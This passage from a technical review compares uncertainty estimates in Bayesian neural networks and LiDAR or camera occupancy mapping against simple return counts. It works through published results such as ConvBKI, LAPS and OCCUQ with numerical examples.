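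In a linear model these random weights average to zero, so the mean prediction does not change and only the variance rises, as it should for a warning. In a network with nonlinear layers the effects do not cancel, and the mean prediction gets worse too. The published comparison measures accuracy, so it does not show whether the sampled networks became more uncertain as they got worse. Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and mean-field inference are less affected because they stay close to ordinary training. Approximations that do badly in gaps in the training data can therefore do better than accurate sampling when the inputs change.

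The proposed remedy is a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs barely vary. With this prior, the sampled networks came close to deep ensembles on most tests. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) obtains the same predictions by changing the likelihood instead of the prior. The same weakness appeared again in *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024), where a learned sampler whose predictions resemble those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did well under mild image corruption but worst of all the methods under severe corruption. Deep ensembles beat it at every level of corruption.

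### Testing one region at a time

Theory does not guarantee that a trained network's uncertainty is reliable, so one has to test it. Comparing weights is an awkward test because two approximations of the posterior can have very different weights and still make the same predictions. Exchanging two hidden units together with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, so a layer of 50 units has about $3\times10^{64}$ equivalent orderings. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) shows how these symmetries multiply the peaks of the posterior without adding different functions.

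Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, in *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, propose testing a network's predictions separately in different regions of the input space. A single calibration score can hide opposite errors, because a network that is too confident on motorways and too cautious in car parks may look well calibrated on average.

To find the regions, they train a reference network with a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a second network with the cheaper method under test. At every test input, they compute the Wasserstein distance between the two predicted distributions, which is the average distance probability must be moved to turn one into the other. A large distance suggests that training data were missing near that input. They smooth the distances, split the input range at the points where the distance crosses a critical value, and require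 a minimum number of test points in most regions.

They then test calibration in each region. For a single output, one of their statistics is

$$\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{(y_s-\mu_s)^2}{\sigma_s^2},$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the predicted mean and variance for the $s$-th of $S$ test points. It should be close to 1. With 200 points and a 1% significance level, a value above about 1.28 indicates too little uncertainty or a biased mean, and a value below about 0.76 indicates too much uncertainty. A second test, which does not assume Gaussian errors, checks whether the 95% intervals contain about 95% of the outcomes.

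In the first experiment, the networks learned a noisy cubic curve from 2,000 points between −5 and 5, after the experimenters removed the middle 30%. The tests rejected the regions beyond ±5 for every method. In the gap, however, two mean-field methods passed, while two methods based on Kalman filters made overconfident or biased predictions. A count of nearby training points would have marked the gap as unreliable for all four. The mean-field networks could be trusted there without local data because the cubic is smooth enough to interpolate. This supports the idea that a model can improve on a count, but the evidence comes from one curve with one input variable.

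The method would need a lot of work before it could certify a map. Walker and colleagues have demonstrated it only for one input and one output, and they have yet to work out how to divide a space of several dimensions into regions. It needs a second network trained by slow sampling. It also needs labelled test points in every region, including those where training data are missing; the cubic experiment used 200 per region. For a map, those labels would have to come from another survey, and the operator could then add the new scans directly to the map.

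### Can the two parts be separated?

Depeweg and colleagues proposed basing decisions on their decomposition of uncertainty, which assumes that the two parts can be measured separately. Gal, Hron and Kendall wrote in 2017 that their tools separate the two "with ease". In their test on synthetic data, generated from a line with a known amount of noise, the estimates changed as they should.

Later work, summarised by Rosso and colleagues, has challenged this for classification. Wimmer and colleagues (2023) argued that the two terms do not simply add up in complex models. Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) found that the two measures often rise and fall together in image classification, and de Jong's group also stressed how hard they are to separate. In Rosso and colleagues' own experiments, the measured aleatoric part often fell as the dataset grew, which true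 aleatoric uncertainty should not do.

The occupancy table above shows how this can happen even when the Bayesian calculation is exact. A cell that nobody has scanned has an expected entropy of 0.72 bits and a mutual information of 0.28 bits, so the formula counts most of the ignorance as aleatoric. The aleatoric figure is 0.07 after 100 stopped pulses and 0.99 after an even split, although only the estimate of the cell's noise has changed. In the height example, the noise variance stayed at 0.25 only because the model was given that value from the start. The aleatoric figure is therefore least reliable in cells with little data, where the distinction would matter most.

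*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) trains classifiers on images whose true class probabilities are known, so a network's avoidable error can be calculated separately from its unavoidable error. The avoidable error kept shrinking as a power of the dataset size even where the total loss had levelled off. One small architecture departed from this trend. It was overconfident when trained on few images, and its avoidable error spiked between about 2,000 and 10,000 images before falling again. The two kinds of error are thus distinct quantities, but separating them required true probabilities, which are not available for street maps.

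*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that only part of the avoidable error shows up as disagreement within an ensemble. That share grows with model size, even though the disagreement itself shrinks. The rest is error that all the ensemble's members have in common, as when every sampled network labels an empty map cell as occupied. At the larger sizes, disagreement predicted the reference measure of epistemic uncertainty better than entropy did, which is evidence that separating disagreement from the rest of the uncertainty provides some information. Perception networks in cars are usually far smaller than language models, so if the same trend held for them, disagreement would reveal a smaller share of their avoidable error.

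## LiDAR mapping experiments: uncertainty compared with the number of returns

To improve on a return count, a mapping model needs another source of information, such as what rooms and streets usually look like.

### Glass walls and table tops

Many indoor robots carry one laser that scans a single horizontal plane. Its pulses pass through glass walls, and below a table top they hit only the legs. Thousands of pulses may cross a cell that contains glass without producing a return, so the laser map marks the cell as free. Counting pulses does not reveal this error, because the cell looks as well observed as the open floor beside it.

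Verdoja, Lundell and Kyrki (2018), in *Deep Network Uncertainty Maps for Indoor Navigation*, addressed this problem with a network they had already trained to infer such obstacles from the rest of the scan. The network predicts the distance to the nearest point, at any height, that the robot could hit in each of 128 directions. They then trained a second network to estimate the likely size of the error in each predicted distance. This network takes the scan and the 128 predictions, and outputs the width $u$ of an error distribution for each direction.

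They tried two shapes for that distribution. One was the Gaussian and the other was the Laplace distribution, which gives an error $e$ the density

$$p(e)=\frac{1}{2u}\,e^{-|e|/u}.$$

Large errors are much more probable under the Laplace distribution than the Gaussian. If both have the same standard deviation, an error of more than five standard deviations has a probability of about one in 1,200 under the Laplace and one in 1.7 million under the Gaussian. A network would make such errors if it usually recognised a glass pane but sometimes missed it and predicted the distance to the wall behind.

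The training data were 39,508 scans from two floors of a university building, each paired with the true obstacle distances. For the test, the team drove a robot around the same floors again and collected 43,790 scans. They compared their two error models against Monte Carlo dropout, which used a dropout rate of 50% and 50 runs per scan. The score is the average log-likelihood, which is higher when the predicted uncertainty fits the actual errors better.

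| Error model | Second floor | Third floor |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | −2.55 | −4.63 |
| Error network, Gaussian | −1.42 | 1.48 |
| Error network, Laplace | 1.65 | 3.25 |

The advantage of Laplace over Gaussian is convincing because the two versions differ only in the error distribution they assume. The comparison with dropout is less fair because the dropout score used only the variance of the 50 predictions, which is the epistemic part, while the error network learned to predict the whole error. Adding a noise term to the dropout variance might have narrowed the gap. The error network has a single set of weights, so it is not a Bayesian neural network.

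Verdoja and colleagues also compared uncertainty with range. The uncertainty from dropout rose strongly with the predicted distance, an effect Osband had described in 2016, whereas the output of the error network showed no such pattern. They argue that uncertainty should not depend on distance for this sensor, and that the effect of distance outweighed every other influence on the dropout variance. If so, sorting the predictions by range would have given much the same order as sorting them by dropout uncertainty, without the 50 runs. Because of this effect, dropout gave nearly every short distance a low uncertainty, including the wrong ones, so tables and windows were missing from the map.

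To build the map, the algorithm converts each predicted distance into occupancy probabilities along the beam. These are near 0 in front of the predicted obstacle, rise around it, and settle at 0.5 further back, where the beam provides no information. A wide error distribution makes the rise gradual. The algorithm then adds up the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, from all the scans, after multiplying each by 0.01. If 50 scans each give a cell a probability of 0.7, this factor brings the combined probability to 0.60 instead of almost 1. The reduction is useful because successive scans of the same pane may all contain the same error. The finished map has one occupancy probability per cell and does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

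A simulated robot tested the maps by planning 400 routes across a copy of the second floor. On the plain laser map, 23 routes ran into an obstacle that the laser could not detect. The Laplace map led to no collisions, but the Gaussian map led to 71 and the dropout map to 76. Planning with badly fitted uncertainty therefore led to about three times as many collisions as planning with no uncertainty estimate.

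The absence of collisions is encouraging, but even 400 independent routes without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.75%. The networks had also trained on scans from that floor. No run combined the predicted distances with a fixed safety margin, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of using the uncertainty from the benefit of predicting the glass.

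### Continuous occupancy maps

A Bayesian Hilbert map replaces the grid with a smooth function of position. Tompkins, Senanayake and Ramos (2020), in *Online Domain Adaptation for Occupancy Mapping*, describe it as Bayesian logistic regression on kernel features. One places $M$ kernels at positions $h_m$ across the area and models the probability that a point $x$ is occupied as

$$p(x)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-h_m\rVert^2}\Big),$$

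where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Each return serves as an example of occupied space, and random points between the return and the sensor serve as examples of free space. The weights $w_m$ have a Gaussian distribution. This is the same arrangement as the Bayesian last layer in the theory of shared features, except that the features are simple bumps instead of the output of a trained network.

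The variance of the weights falls as measurements accumulate, but some measurements reduce it more than others. Under the usual Gaussian approximation, a measurement at a place where the model predicts occupancy $p$ adds precision in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. A hundred measurements at $p=0.99$ therefore add about as much precision as four at $p=0.5$. The variance thus depends on more than the number of measurements, although this mostly affects cells that already have plenty of data.

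Tompkins and colleagues plot an example scan in which the weight variances are high in the area with no observations. A return count of zero would mark the same region.

These maps take a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of the number of kernels. A more accurate version, which also learns the position and width of each kernel, needs over 10,000 kernels for 100 square metres and about ten minutes on a graphics processor. Tompkins and colleagues shorten this by storing sectors of earlier scans together with the kernels learned from them. They then find the stored sector that best matches a new scan and move its kernels into place. In the basic form of this procedure, the kernels keep their old variances, which reflect how much data the old scene had and may not suit the new one.

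Le and Zhi (2026), in *ContraMap*, do without the Bayesian calculation. They scatter random points over the whole area, give them the label "uncertain", and train an ordinary softmax classifier on these points together with the real measurements. The output for the extra class serves as the uncertainty. If the classifier is flexible and well trained, that output approximates

$$p_{\text{uncertain}}(x)=\frac{n}{n+d(x)},$$

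where $n$ is the density of random points and $d(x)$ is the density of measured points around $x$. Le and Zhi use this relation to argue that the score rises with distance from the data. The same relation implies that the score is a smoothed count of measurements, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

For example, in a map of 10,000 cells with 100,000 measured points and as many random ones, each cell has 10 random points. A cell with 990 measured points gets an uncertainty of 0.01, one with 10 gets 0.5, and an unobserved cell gets 1. Ranking the cells by their number of measured points would give the same order. The values also depend on the number of random points. In tabletop scenes, too many random points damaged the map, so Le and Zhi cut their number to 2.5% of the measured points. At that ratio, the cell with 10 measured points would get 0.02 instead of 0.5. Le and Zhi claim only that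 the score puts places in a useful order, not that it is calibrated.

The experiments show that the method is fast and leaves the map about as accurate as before. They used laser data from five sites and tested the predicted occupancy on a held-out tenth of the points. The AUROC for telling occupied from free points was between 0.96 and 0.99 for every method at every site, and the methods never differed by more than 0.006. The run times differed far more, as the figures for two of the sites show.

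| Site and method | Training (seconds) | Computing the map (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, Bayesian Hilbert map | 288 | 65 |
| Intel, ContraMap | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Edmonton, Bayesian Hilbert map | 790 | 406 |
| Edmonton, ContraMap | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The experiments also used street scenes from SemanticKITTI, a set of car-mounted LiDAR scans with a class label on every point. The measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by their combined extent, then averages the result over the classes. The extra class raised mIoU to 0.84, from 0.81 with a non-Bayesian Hilbert map, so the random points may have sharpened the boundaries between classes. Both methods took over 200 seconds to compute the output, which is much too long for a moving car.

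None of these scores measures the quality of the uncertainty. Le and Zhi assess it by inspecting the maps, where unobserved regions appear bright, and by using toy datasets, where ContraMap resembles a Gaussian process more closely than dropout or deep ensembles do. This Gaussian process is uncertain far from its data, so the resemblance again shows that the uncertainty score depends on where there is data.

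### Class maps with a count in the formula

In ConvBKI, the link between uncertainty and return count is explicit. Wilson, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ConvBKI*, first run an ordinary segmentation network, which gives every LiDAR point a softmax probability for each class. Each voxel keeps a running total $\alpha_c$ for each class $c$, and every new point adds its class probabilities to the totals of the voxels around it. A point at the centre of a voxel has weight 1, and the weight falls to 0 over a distance that the method learns separately for each class, horizontally and vertically. A point on a pole therefore adds more to the voxels above and below it than to those beside it. With $\eta=\sum_c\alpha_c$ for the sum of all the totals, the estimated probability of class $c$ and its variance are

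$$\mu_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{\eta},\qquad \mathrm{Var}_c=\frac{\mu_c(1-\mu_c)}{1+\eta}.$$

Apart from a tiny starting value, $\eta$ is a weighted count of the points near the voxel. The variance is therefore lower where there are more points and higher where their labels conflict.

| Weighted number of points | Average probability of the leading class | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
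| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.0005 |

The voxel with a single point at probability 0.999 has the same variance as the one with 100 points at 0.95, so one overconfident label can hide how little evidence there is. The number of returns would distinguish the two voxels.

The system is fast enough for driving. On one street dataset, it updated its map 44 times a second, compared with twice a second for its predecessor. Wilson and colleagues then tested it on an off-road vehicle with a 64-channel LiDAR that produced about 40,000 points per scan. They had trained it on an off-road dataset with no class for buildings, but one of the two test sites was a paintball ground with several buildings.

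The system labelled the buildings mostly as tree, with patches of grass and bush on horizontal parts and patches of pedestrian on narrow vertical parts. Wilson and colleagues consider these reasonable guesses, since a tree is also a large obstacle that a vehicle cannot drive through. They report high variance on the parts of the larger building labelled as pole, grass or bush, and attribute it to sparse points, but do not report it for the larger part labelled as tree. Variance was also high in dense foliage, along the borders between classes, and on a tractor, another kind of object missing from the training data. In most of these places the points were sparse or the labels mixed, which the formula requires for high variance. These observations come from inspecting pictures of the maps, without measuring an error rate or comparing variance with the number of points.

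Another experiment in the paper comes closer to separating the variance from the number of returns. Wilson and colleagues trained the system on simulated streets and ran it on real scans from SemanticKITTI. The mIoU was 24.2%, and the variance was high. They then replaced the segmentation network with one trained on real scans and left the mapping step unchanged. The mIoU rose to 46.6%, and the variance fell. Both runs used the same scans, so the number of returns did not change. The variance therefore carries some information about label quality that the count lacks. But the variance comparison is again by eye, and it is between whole maps, so it doesn't show whether the variance can identify mislabelled voxels within one map.

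Whether the variance reveals wrong labels depends on why they are wrong. When Wilson and colleagues replaced some labels with random ones, the errors conflicted with each other, so they averaged out at low noise levels and raised the variance. Systematic errors do not conflict in this way, and the paper acknowledges that the variance reflects them only if the object is easier to recognise from some viewpoints than from others. Road and pavement, for example, are hard to tell apart by LiDAR but easier from some viewpoints, so their labels disagreed and the variance was high. If the network labels a wall as a tree from every side, each new scan lowers the variance and makes the wrong label look more reliable. Each scan also adds returns, so the number of returns would not reveal the error either.

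Moving objects also leave errors in the map. In the simulated streets, a walking pedestrian left a trail of voxels labelled as pedestrian, because ConvBKI does not distinguish moving objects from static ones. Seen from above, only 10.5% of the cells labelled as pedestrian were correct. The returns in the trail were real and most of their labels probably agreed, so neither the number of returns nor the variance would reveal that the person had gone.

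### Neural distance fields

A neural distance field is a network that takes a position and returns the distance to the nearest surface, positive on one side and negative on the other. *LAPS* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a field from LiDAR scans as they arrive. Training on new scans can degrade the parts of the map that the network learned earlier, so the system stores old training samples and mixes them with new ones. It uses an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to choose which stored samples to train on.

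The estimate comes from a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained solution. (It has nothing to do with the Laplace distribution, apart from the name.) The method considers small displacements of the map at the points of a grid. If displacing the map at one grid point would noticeably change the predictions for the training samples, those samples determine the geometry there and the uncertainty is low. Lee and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so the variance for parameter $k$ is

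$$\sigma_k^2=\frac{1}{\gamma^{-2}+\sum_n J_{nk}^2},$$

where $\gamma^2$ is the prior variance and $J_{nk}$ is the sensitivity of the prediction for sample $n$ to that parameter.

If all $n$ samples near a grid point have the same sensitivity $J$, the formula becomes $1/(\gamma^{-2}+nJ^2)$. This has the same form as the variance of a cell with its own weight, $1/(a+nb)$, which depends only on the count. The diagonal approximation also drops the correlations that could help the model predict the hidden section of a straight wall from the visible part. The variance still doesn't depend only on the count, because the sensitivities vary. For example, the training distance is constant in open space more than 30 centimetres from any surface, so a small displacement there should change little and extra samples should hardly lower the variance.

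Lee and colleagues tested whether training on uncertain regions improves the map, using a recording from a handheld LiDAR in Oxford. They tested two components of LAPS. The first draws 1,000 of the 16,384 samples in each batch from voxels with high uncertainty, and the second limits how many samples the system stores per voxel. Recall is the share of the true surface that lies within 20 centimetres of the reconstructed one. The F1-score combines recall with the share of the reconstructed surface that lies within 20 centimetres of the true one.

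| Stored samples | Samples chosen for training | Recall (%) | F1-score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | At random | 78.80 | 82.96 |
| All | Some from uncertain voxels | 80.17 | 83.62 |
| At most 256 per voxel, kept at random | At random | 81.61 | 84.35 |
| At most 256 per voxel, most reliable kept | At random | 81.74 | 84.44 |
| At most 256 per voxel, most reliable kept | Some from uncertain voxels | 81.81 | 84.65 |

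A count-based rule, which limited each voxel to 256 randomly selected samples, improved the F1-score by 1.39 points. Using uncertainty alone improved it by 0.66 points, and adding uncertainty to the limit improved it by another 0.21. These figures come from a single recording and the table shows no spread over repeated runs, so the 0.21-point gain could be chance. The uncertainty step took between 11 and 19 milliseconds per scan on four recordings, which is probably fast enough for use in a car.

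Lee and colleagues warn that the training distances can be wrong even when uncertainty is low. LAPS measures these distances along the laser beam, which gives the true distance to the surface only if the beam hits the surface head-on. If the beam arrives at 60 degrees from the perpendicular, a point 20 centimetres in front of the wall along the beam is only 10 centimetres from the wall. A vehicle that always passes a wall at the same angle collects thousands of samples with this error, and each one reduces the uncertainty.

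Feng, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *NARUTO*, found a more basic fault in a learned uncertainty, which often had random values in unobserved areas, where it should have been high. Their system explores simulated rooms with a colour-and-depth camera instead of a LiDAR, and chooses where to look next by seeking out uncertain surfaces. In one version, they trained a small network to predict the variance at each position, using Kendall and Gal's loss for learning noise without labels. That loss includes only places the camera has measured, but any change to the network's weights also changes its output everywhere else.

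In one experiment, a grid of adjustable values replaced the network. The values all start high, and training changes them only where there are observations. On eight indoor scenes, the grid raised the share of the true surface reconstructed to within 5 centimetres from 94.6% to 97.2%. Reconstruction with the grid became more complete as total uncertainty fell, but the two had no strong relation with the network. In unobserved areas, however, the grid keeps its starting values, and a count of zero returns would identify the same areas. The result applies to networks that have a single set of weights and predict their own noise. Sampled networks could behave differently, since their predictions can disagree where there are no data.

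### Returns that contradict each other

Distance can also be ambiguous where the return count is high. When a laser beam meets a wire screen in front of a wall, some pulses return from the screen and others from the wall. McDermott and Rife (2024), in *A Probabilistic Formulation of LiDAR Mapping with Neural Radiance Fields*, point out that a network trained to predict one distance with a squared-error loss will predict the average. If half the pulses return from 10 metres and half from 14, it places a surface at 12 metres, where there is nothing, and more scans reinforce the error.

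Their network instead stores, for every point in space, the probability density $\sigma$ that a pulse arriving there reflects. The probability that a pulse has returned from somewhere within distance $s$ is then

$$C(s)=1-\exp\Big(-\int_0^s\sigma(r)\,dr\Big).$$

For the screen and the wall, $C$ rises from 0 to 0.5 at 10 metres and from 0.5 to 1 at 14 metres. One can draw the scene twice, using the distances where $C$ reaches 0.1 and 0.9. In an example from McDermott and Rife, the two pictures are identical at solid walls and differ at windows. The difference is a form of aleatoric uncertainty, and it marks places that would seem well observed from the number of returns. An engineer could detect some of these places without a network, though, by counting the pulses that stopped in each cell and the pulses that passed through it. A cell in a hedge would have many of both.

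### Testing at equal return count

None of the studies by Verdoja and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues, Le and Zhi, and Lee and colleagues reports how well uncertainty ranks wrong map cells above correct ones, either overall or among cells with the same number of returns. Le and Zhi tested dropout and deep ensembles only on toy datasets. The only network in the four studies that builds a map from different sets of weights is the 2018 dropout network, and that study compared uncertainty with range, not the number of returns. An overall AUROC would not have been enough, because a model can get a high AUROC just by reproducing the number of returns.

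Suppose an independent survey has identified which of 1,000 map cells are wrong. Half the cells have few LiDAR returns and half have many. The model is uncertain about all the cells with few returns and none of the others.

| Cells | Wrong | Correct | Model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 sparse | 100 | 400 | High |
| 500 dense | 10 | 490 | Low |

The 110 wrong cells and 890 correct ones form 97,900 pairs of one wrong and one correct cell. The wrong cell has the higher uncertainty in 49,000 pairs, and the two are equal in another 44,900. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 71,450 divided by 97,900, or about 0.73. This moderately good score comes entirely from the difference in uncertainty between sparse and dense cells. Within each group, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The model's uncertainty therefore adds no information beyond the number of returns, and a rule that flags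 cells with few returns would also score 0.73.

Suppose a second model flags 80% of the wrong cells and 20% of the correct ones in both groups. Its overall AUROC is 0.80, only slightly better than 0.73, but it is also 0.80 within each group. To see how much this helps, suppose an operator can resurvey only 160 cells and picks at random among cells with tied rankings.

| Ranking | AUROC, all cells | AUROC, equal count | Wrong cells found among 160, on average |
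|---|---|---|---|
| Return count | 0.73 | 0.50 | 32 |
| Second model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 53 |
| Both together | 0.87 | 0.80 | 80 |

The combined ranking starts with the sparse cells that the model flags, and half of those cells are wrong. The second model is therefore worth its computation, mainly when used together with the number of returns.

With real data, the groups have to be narrow. If one group contains every cell with between 1 and 50 returns, a model that only computes $1/(a+nb)$ will rank a cell with 2 returns above one with 40 and get an AUROC above 0.5 within the group. One safeguard is to compute the AUROC of the count itself inside each group and split any group where it is clearly above 0.5. The test should also include other easily computed measures, such as range, distance to the nearest return, the number of positions from which the sensor observed the cell, and separate counts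 of stopped and passing pulses. Otherwise a model might get credit for detecting a hedge that the two pulse counts alone would have revealed.

Lee and colleagues had suitable data, reference scans of the Oxford sites from a high-quality tripod-mounted laser scanner, but used them only to score the finished surfaces. It is harder to find enough errors in the dense cells, where the number of returns gives no warning and a model would be most useful. With 10 wrong cells and 490 correct ones, a model that ranks at random will score between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of trials, even if the errors are independent. Neighbouring cells often share an error, which widens that range. At the example's 2% error rate, collecting 100 wrong cells requires a reference survey of about 5,000 dense cells, or more if the errors cluster.

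## Training-data density as a competing warning signal

Training-data density shows whether an object resembles anything in the training set, which a return count does not. Estimating it from a network's own features takes one run, so it is a direct alternative to sampling-based methods, which need several.

### From features to a warning

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, describe a simple way to do this, which later driving studies adapted. The features are the numbers $z$ that a late layer of the network passes to the final classification. After training, one runs the training set through the network once more and records the features of every example. For each class $c$, one computes their mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, which together define a Gaussian. The density at a new input is

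$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$. A low density counts as high epistemic uncertainty. The softmax entropy from the same run measures aleatoric uncertainty, and Mukhoti and colleagues trust it only where the density is high.

Each Gaussian depends on the input through the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$D_c^2=(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c),$$

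which measures how far the input lies from the class mean relative to the spread of the class. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, and cars have a standard deviation of 3 in one and 0.5 in the other. An input 3 units from the mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while an input 3 units away along the second has a squared distance of 36.

The last step is to choose a threshold. If the features of a class are Gaussian, $D_c^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. With two features, 97.5% of the class lies below 7.4, so a test at that level would flag the input with $D_c^2 = 36$. With 32 features, the 97.5% limit is 49.5. Alternatively, an engineer can set the threshold at the density below which, for example, 1% of familiar test inputs fall.

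The method needs only one pass because the network already computes the features, and evaluating a few dozen Gaussians adds little work. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) timed it on a network that labels every pixel in a photograph. It took 264 milliseconds, about the same as an ordinary network, compared with 876 for an ensemble of three networks and 1,577 for five dropout runs.

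Feature density is also closely related to the Bayesian variance of a linear model with shared features, $\phi^\top(aI+b\,\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi$. With plenty of data the prior precision $a$ hardly matters, and the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{nb}\,\phi^\top S^{-1}\phi,\qquad S=\frac1n\Phi^\top\Phi .$$

Apart from the factor $1/(nb)$, this is a squared Mahalanobis distance, measured from zero instead of from a class mean. The factor contains the number of measurements $n$, so if the features stay fixed and every measurement occurs twice, the Bayesian variance halves but the density stays the same. Feature density therefore shows where the training data are concentrated, but not how much data there is. In practice, new data also change the features. When Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues retrained a network on larger and larger sets of handwritten digits, the density at test inputs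 rose.

### Feature collapse

A density fitted to a network's features gives no warning if the network computes the same features for an unfamiliar object as for a familiar one. This can happen because a classifier may discard information it doesn't need to separate its training classes. For example, a network that recognises pedestrians by their tall, narrow shape could compute nearly the same features for a rolled-up carpet standing on end. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) describe this problem, known as feature collapse, in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*.

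The usual remedy is to make the network preserve distances, so that

$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\; d_F\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\;\le\; K_U\,d(x_1,x_2),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two inputs, $d_F$ is the distance between their features, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues encourage this with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual block outputs $x+g(x)$, its input plus a correction. Spectral normalisation limits how much the correction can stretch the difference between two inputs. If it stretches differences by at most a factor of 0.5, two inputs one unit apart are still between 0.5 and 1.5 units apart after the block. But after ten such blocks the guaranteed minimum is only $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, so the case for the remedy rests mainly on experiments. Postels and colleagues add that it is hard to choose a suitable distance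 between complex inputs. At 60 metres, a child and a traffic cone may differ by only a few LiDAR points.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues tested three networks on photographs of everyday objects and used photographs from a separate collection as out-of-distribution inputs. The table shows the AUROC for detecting these out-of-distribution photographs.

| Network | Feature density | Ensemble of three, mutual information | Ensemble of three, predictive entropy |
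|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.594 | 0.555 | 0.512 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.632 | 0.580 | 0.518 |
| VGG-16, no residual connections | 0.517 | 0.566 | 0.519 |

Density scored higher than mutual information in the two networks with residual connections and lower in the one without them, as expected from feature collapse. The comparison is fair because both measure epistemic uncertainty and the architectures match. None of the scores is high enough for a useful warning. On easier tests with small photographs, density and the mutual information of five networks both scored above 0.9 and differed by less than 0.01.

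In *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) shape the features differently, using unlabelled camera images from the new environment. They train the network to give two altered versions of an image the same labels wherever the network is certain, and treat a pixel as uncertain if its features are far from every class average. In the hardest of three driving environments, this improved the AUROC for detecting labelling errors by up to 10.7% over other methods. The operator has to collect the images beforehand.

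### Camera-based occupancy in fog and with missing cameras

*OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) applied feature density to 3D occupancy prediction, in which a network assigns a class, or "unoccupied", to every voxel around the car. Each scene has 640,000 voxels, which are cubes half a metre on a side. The input is six camera images. LiDAR supplies only the correct labels for training and testing, so the results do not show how the method would work on LiDAR input. *OCCUQ* replaced the last part of an existing network with five small layers that have residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fitted one Gaussian per class to the voxels' 32-dimensional feature vectors.

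They compared this estimator with a deep ensemble of five networks and with five runs of Monte Carlo dropout. Each method had to distinguish clean scenes from scenes with one of five corruptions, including fog, snow and missing cameras, each at three levels of severity. Each scene was scored by the average uncertainty of its voxels. In a separate test, they corrupted only the front camera and checked whether uncertainty rose in the affected region. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of clean scenes flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the corrupted ones.

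| Method | AUROC, whole scene | False alarms, whole scene | AUROC, affected region | Seconds per scene | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density | 0.802 | 56% | 0.578 | 0.45 | 7.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.696 | 75% | 0.553 | 2.11 | 35.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.630 | 87% | 0.512 | 2.11 | 7.1 |
| Softmax entropy, one network | 0.541 | 95% | 0.500 | 0.42 | 7.1 |

Density recognised bad images better than the other methods and took about a fifth of the ensemble's time. It was much worse at locating the fault within an image. In the regional test, its AUROC was only slightly above chance, and catching 95% of the corrupted regions meant also flagging 94% of the clean ones. The regional result matters more for mapping than the scene result because an uncertainty map has to show where the fault is.

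Two features of the design favour density. First, the ensemble and dropout scores in the table use predictive entropy, which includes aleatoric uncertainty, so they do not measure the same thing as density. Heidrich and colleagues show the ensemble's mutual information only in a plot for snow, where it also separated the scenes less clearly than density did. Second, they chose the layout of the new layers by its score on this kind of test. The four layouts they tried scored between 0.674 and 0.802, and the lowest would have scored below the ensemble.

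Heidrich and colleagues also used the uncertainty to improve calibration. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a number, the temperature, before the softmax. With two classes and a score difference of 5, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.993 to 0.924. The temperature is normally the same for every input, but they adjusted it according to the uncertainty of the scene.

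| Method | Temperature | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density | Fixed | 0.0284 | 0.0352 |
| Feature density | Adjusted by uncertainty | 0.0199 | 0.0171 |
| Deep ensemble | Fixed | 0.0165 | 0.0193 |
| Deep ensemble | Adjusted by uncertainty | 0.0154 | 0.0173 |

Density halved the single network's calibration error on corrupted scenes. The paper claims better calibration than deep ensembles, but the two methods are almost equally well calibrated on corrupted scenes, and the ensemble is better calibrated on clean ones. On corrupted scenes, the ensemble also assigned higher probability to the correct labels, with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.246, compared with 0.282 for density.

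### Unknown objects in LiDAR scans

*Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* (Shojaei Miandashti, Zou and Mehltretter, 2024) fitted a Gaussian to each class's features in a network that labels vehicle LiDAR scans. Training used SemanticKITTI without its outlier class, which contains rare objects. The test flags a point if its squared Mahalanobis distance to every class exceeds the 97.5% limit for 32 features.

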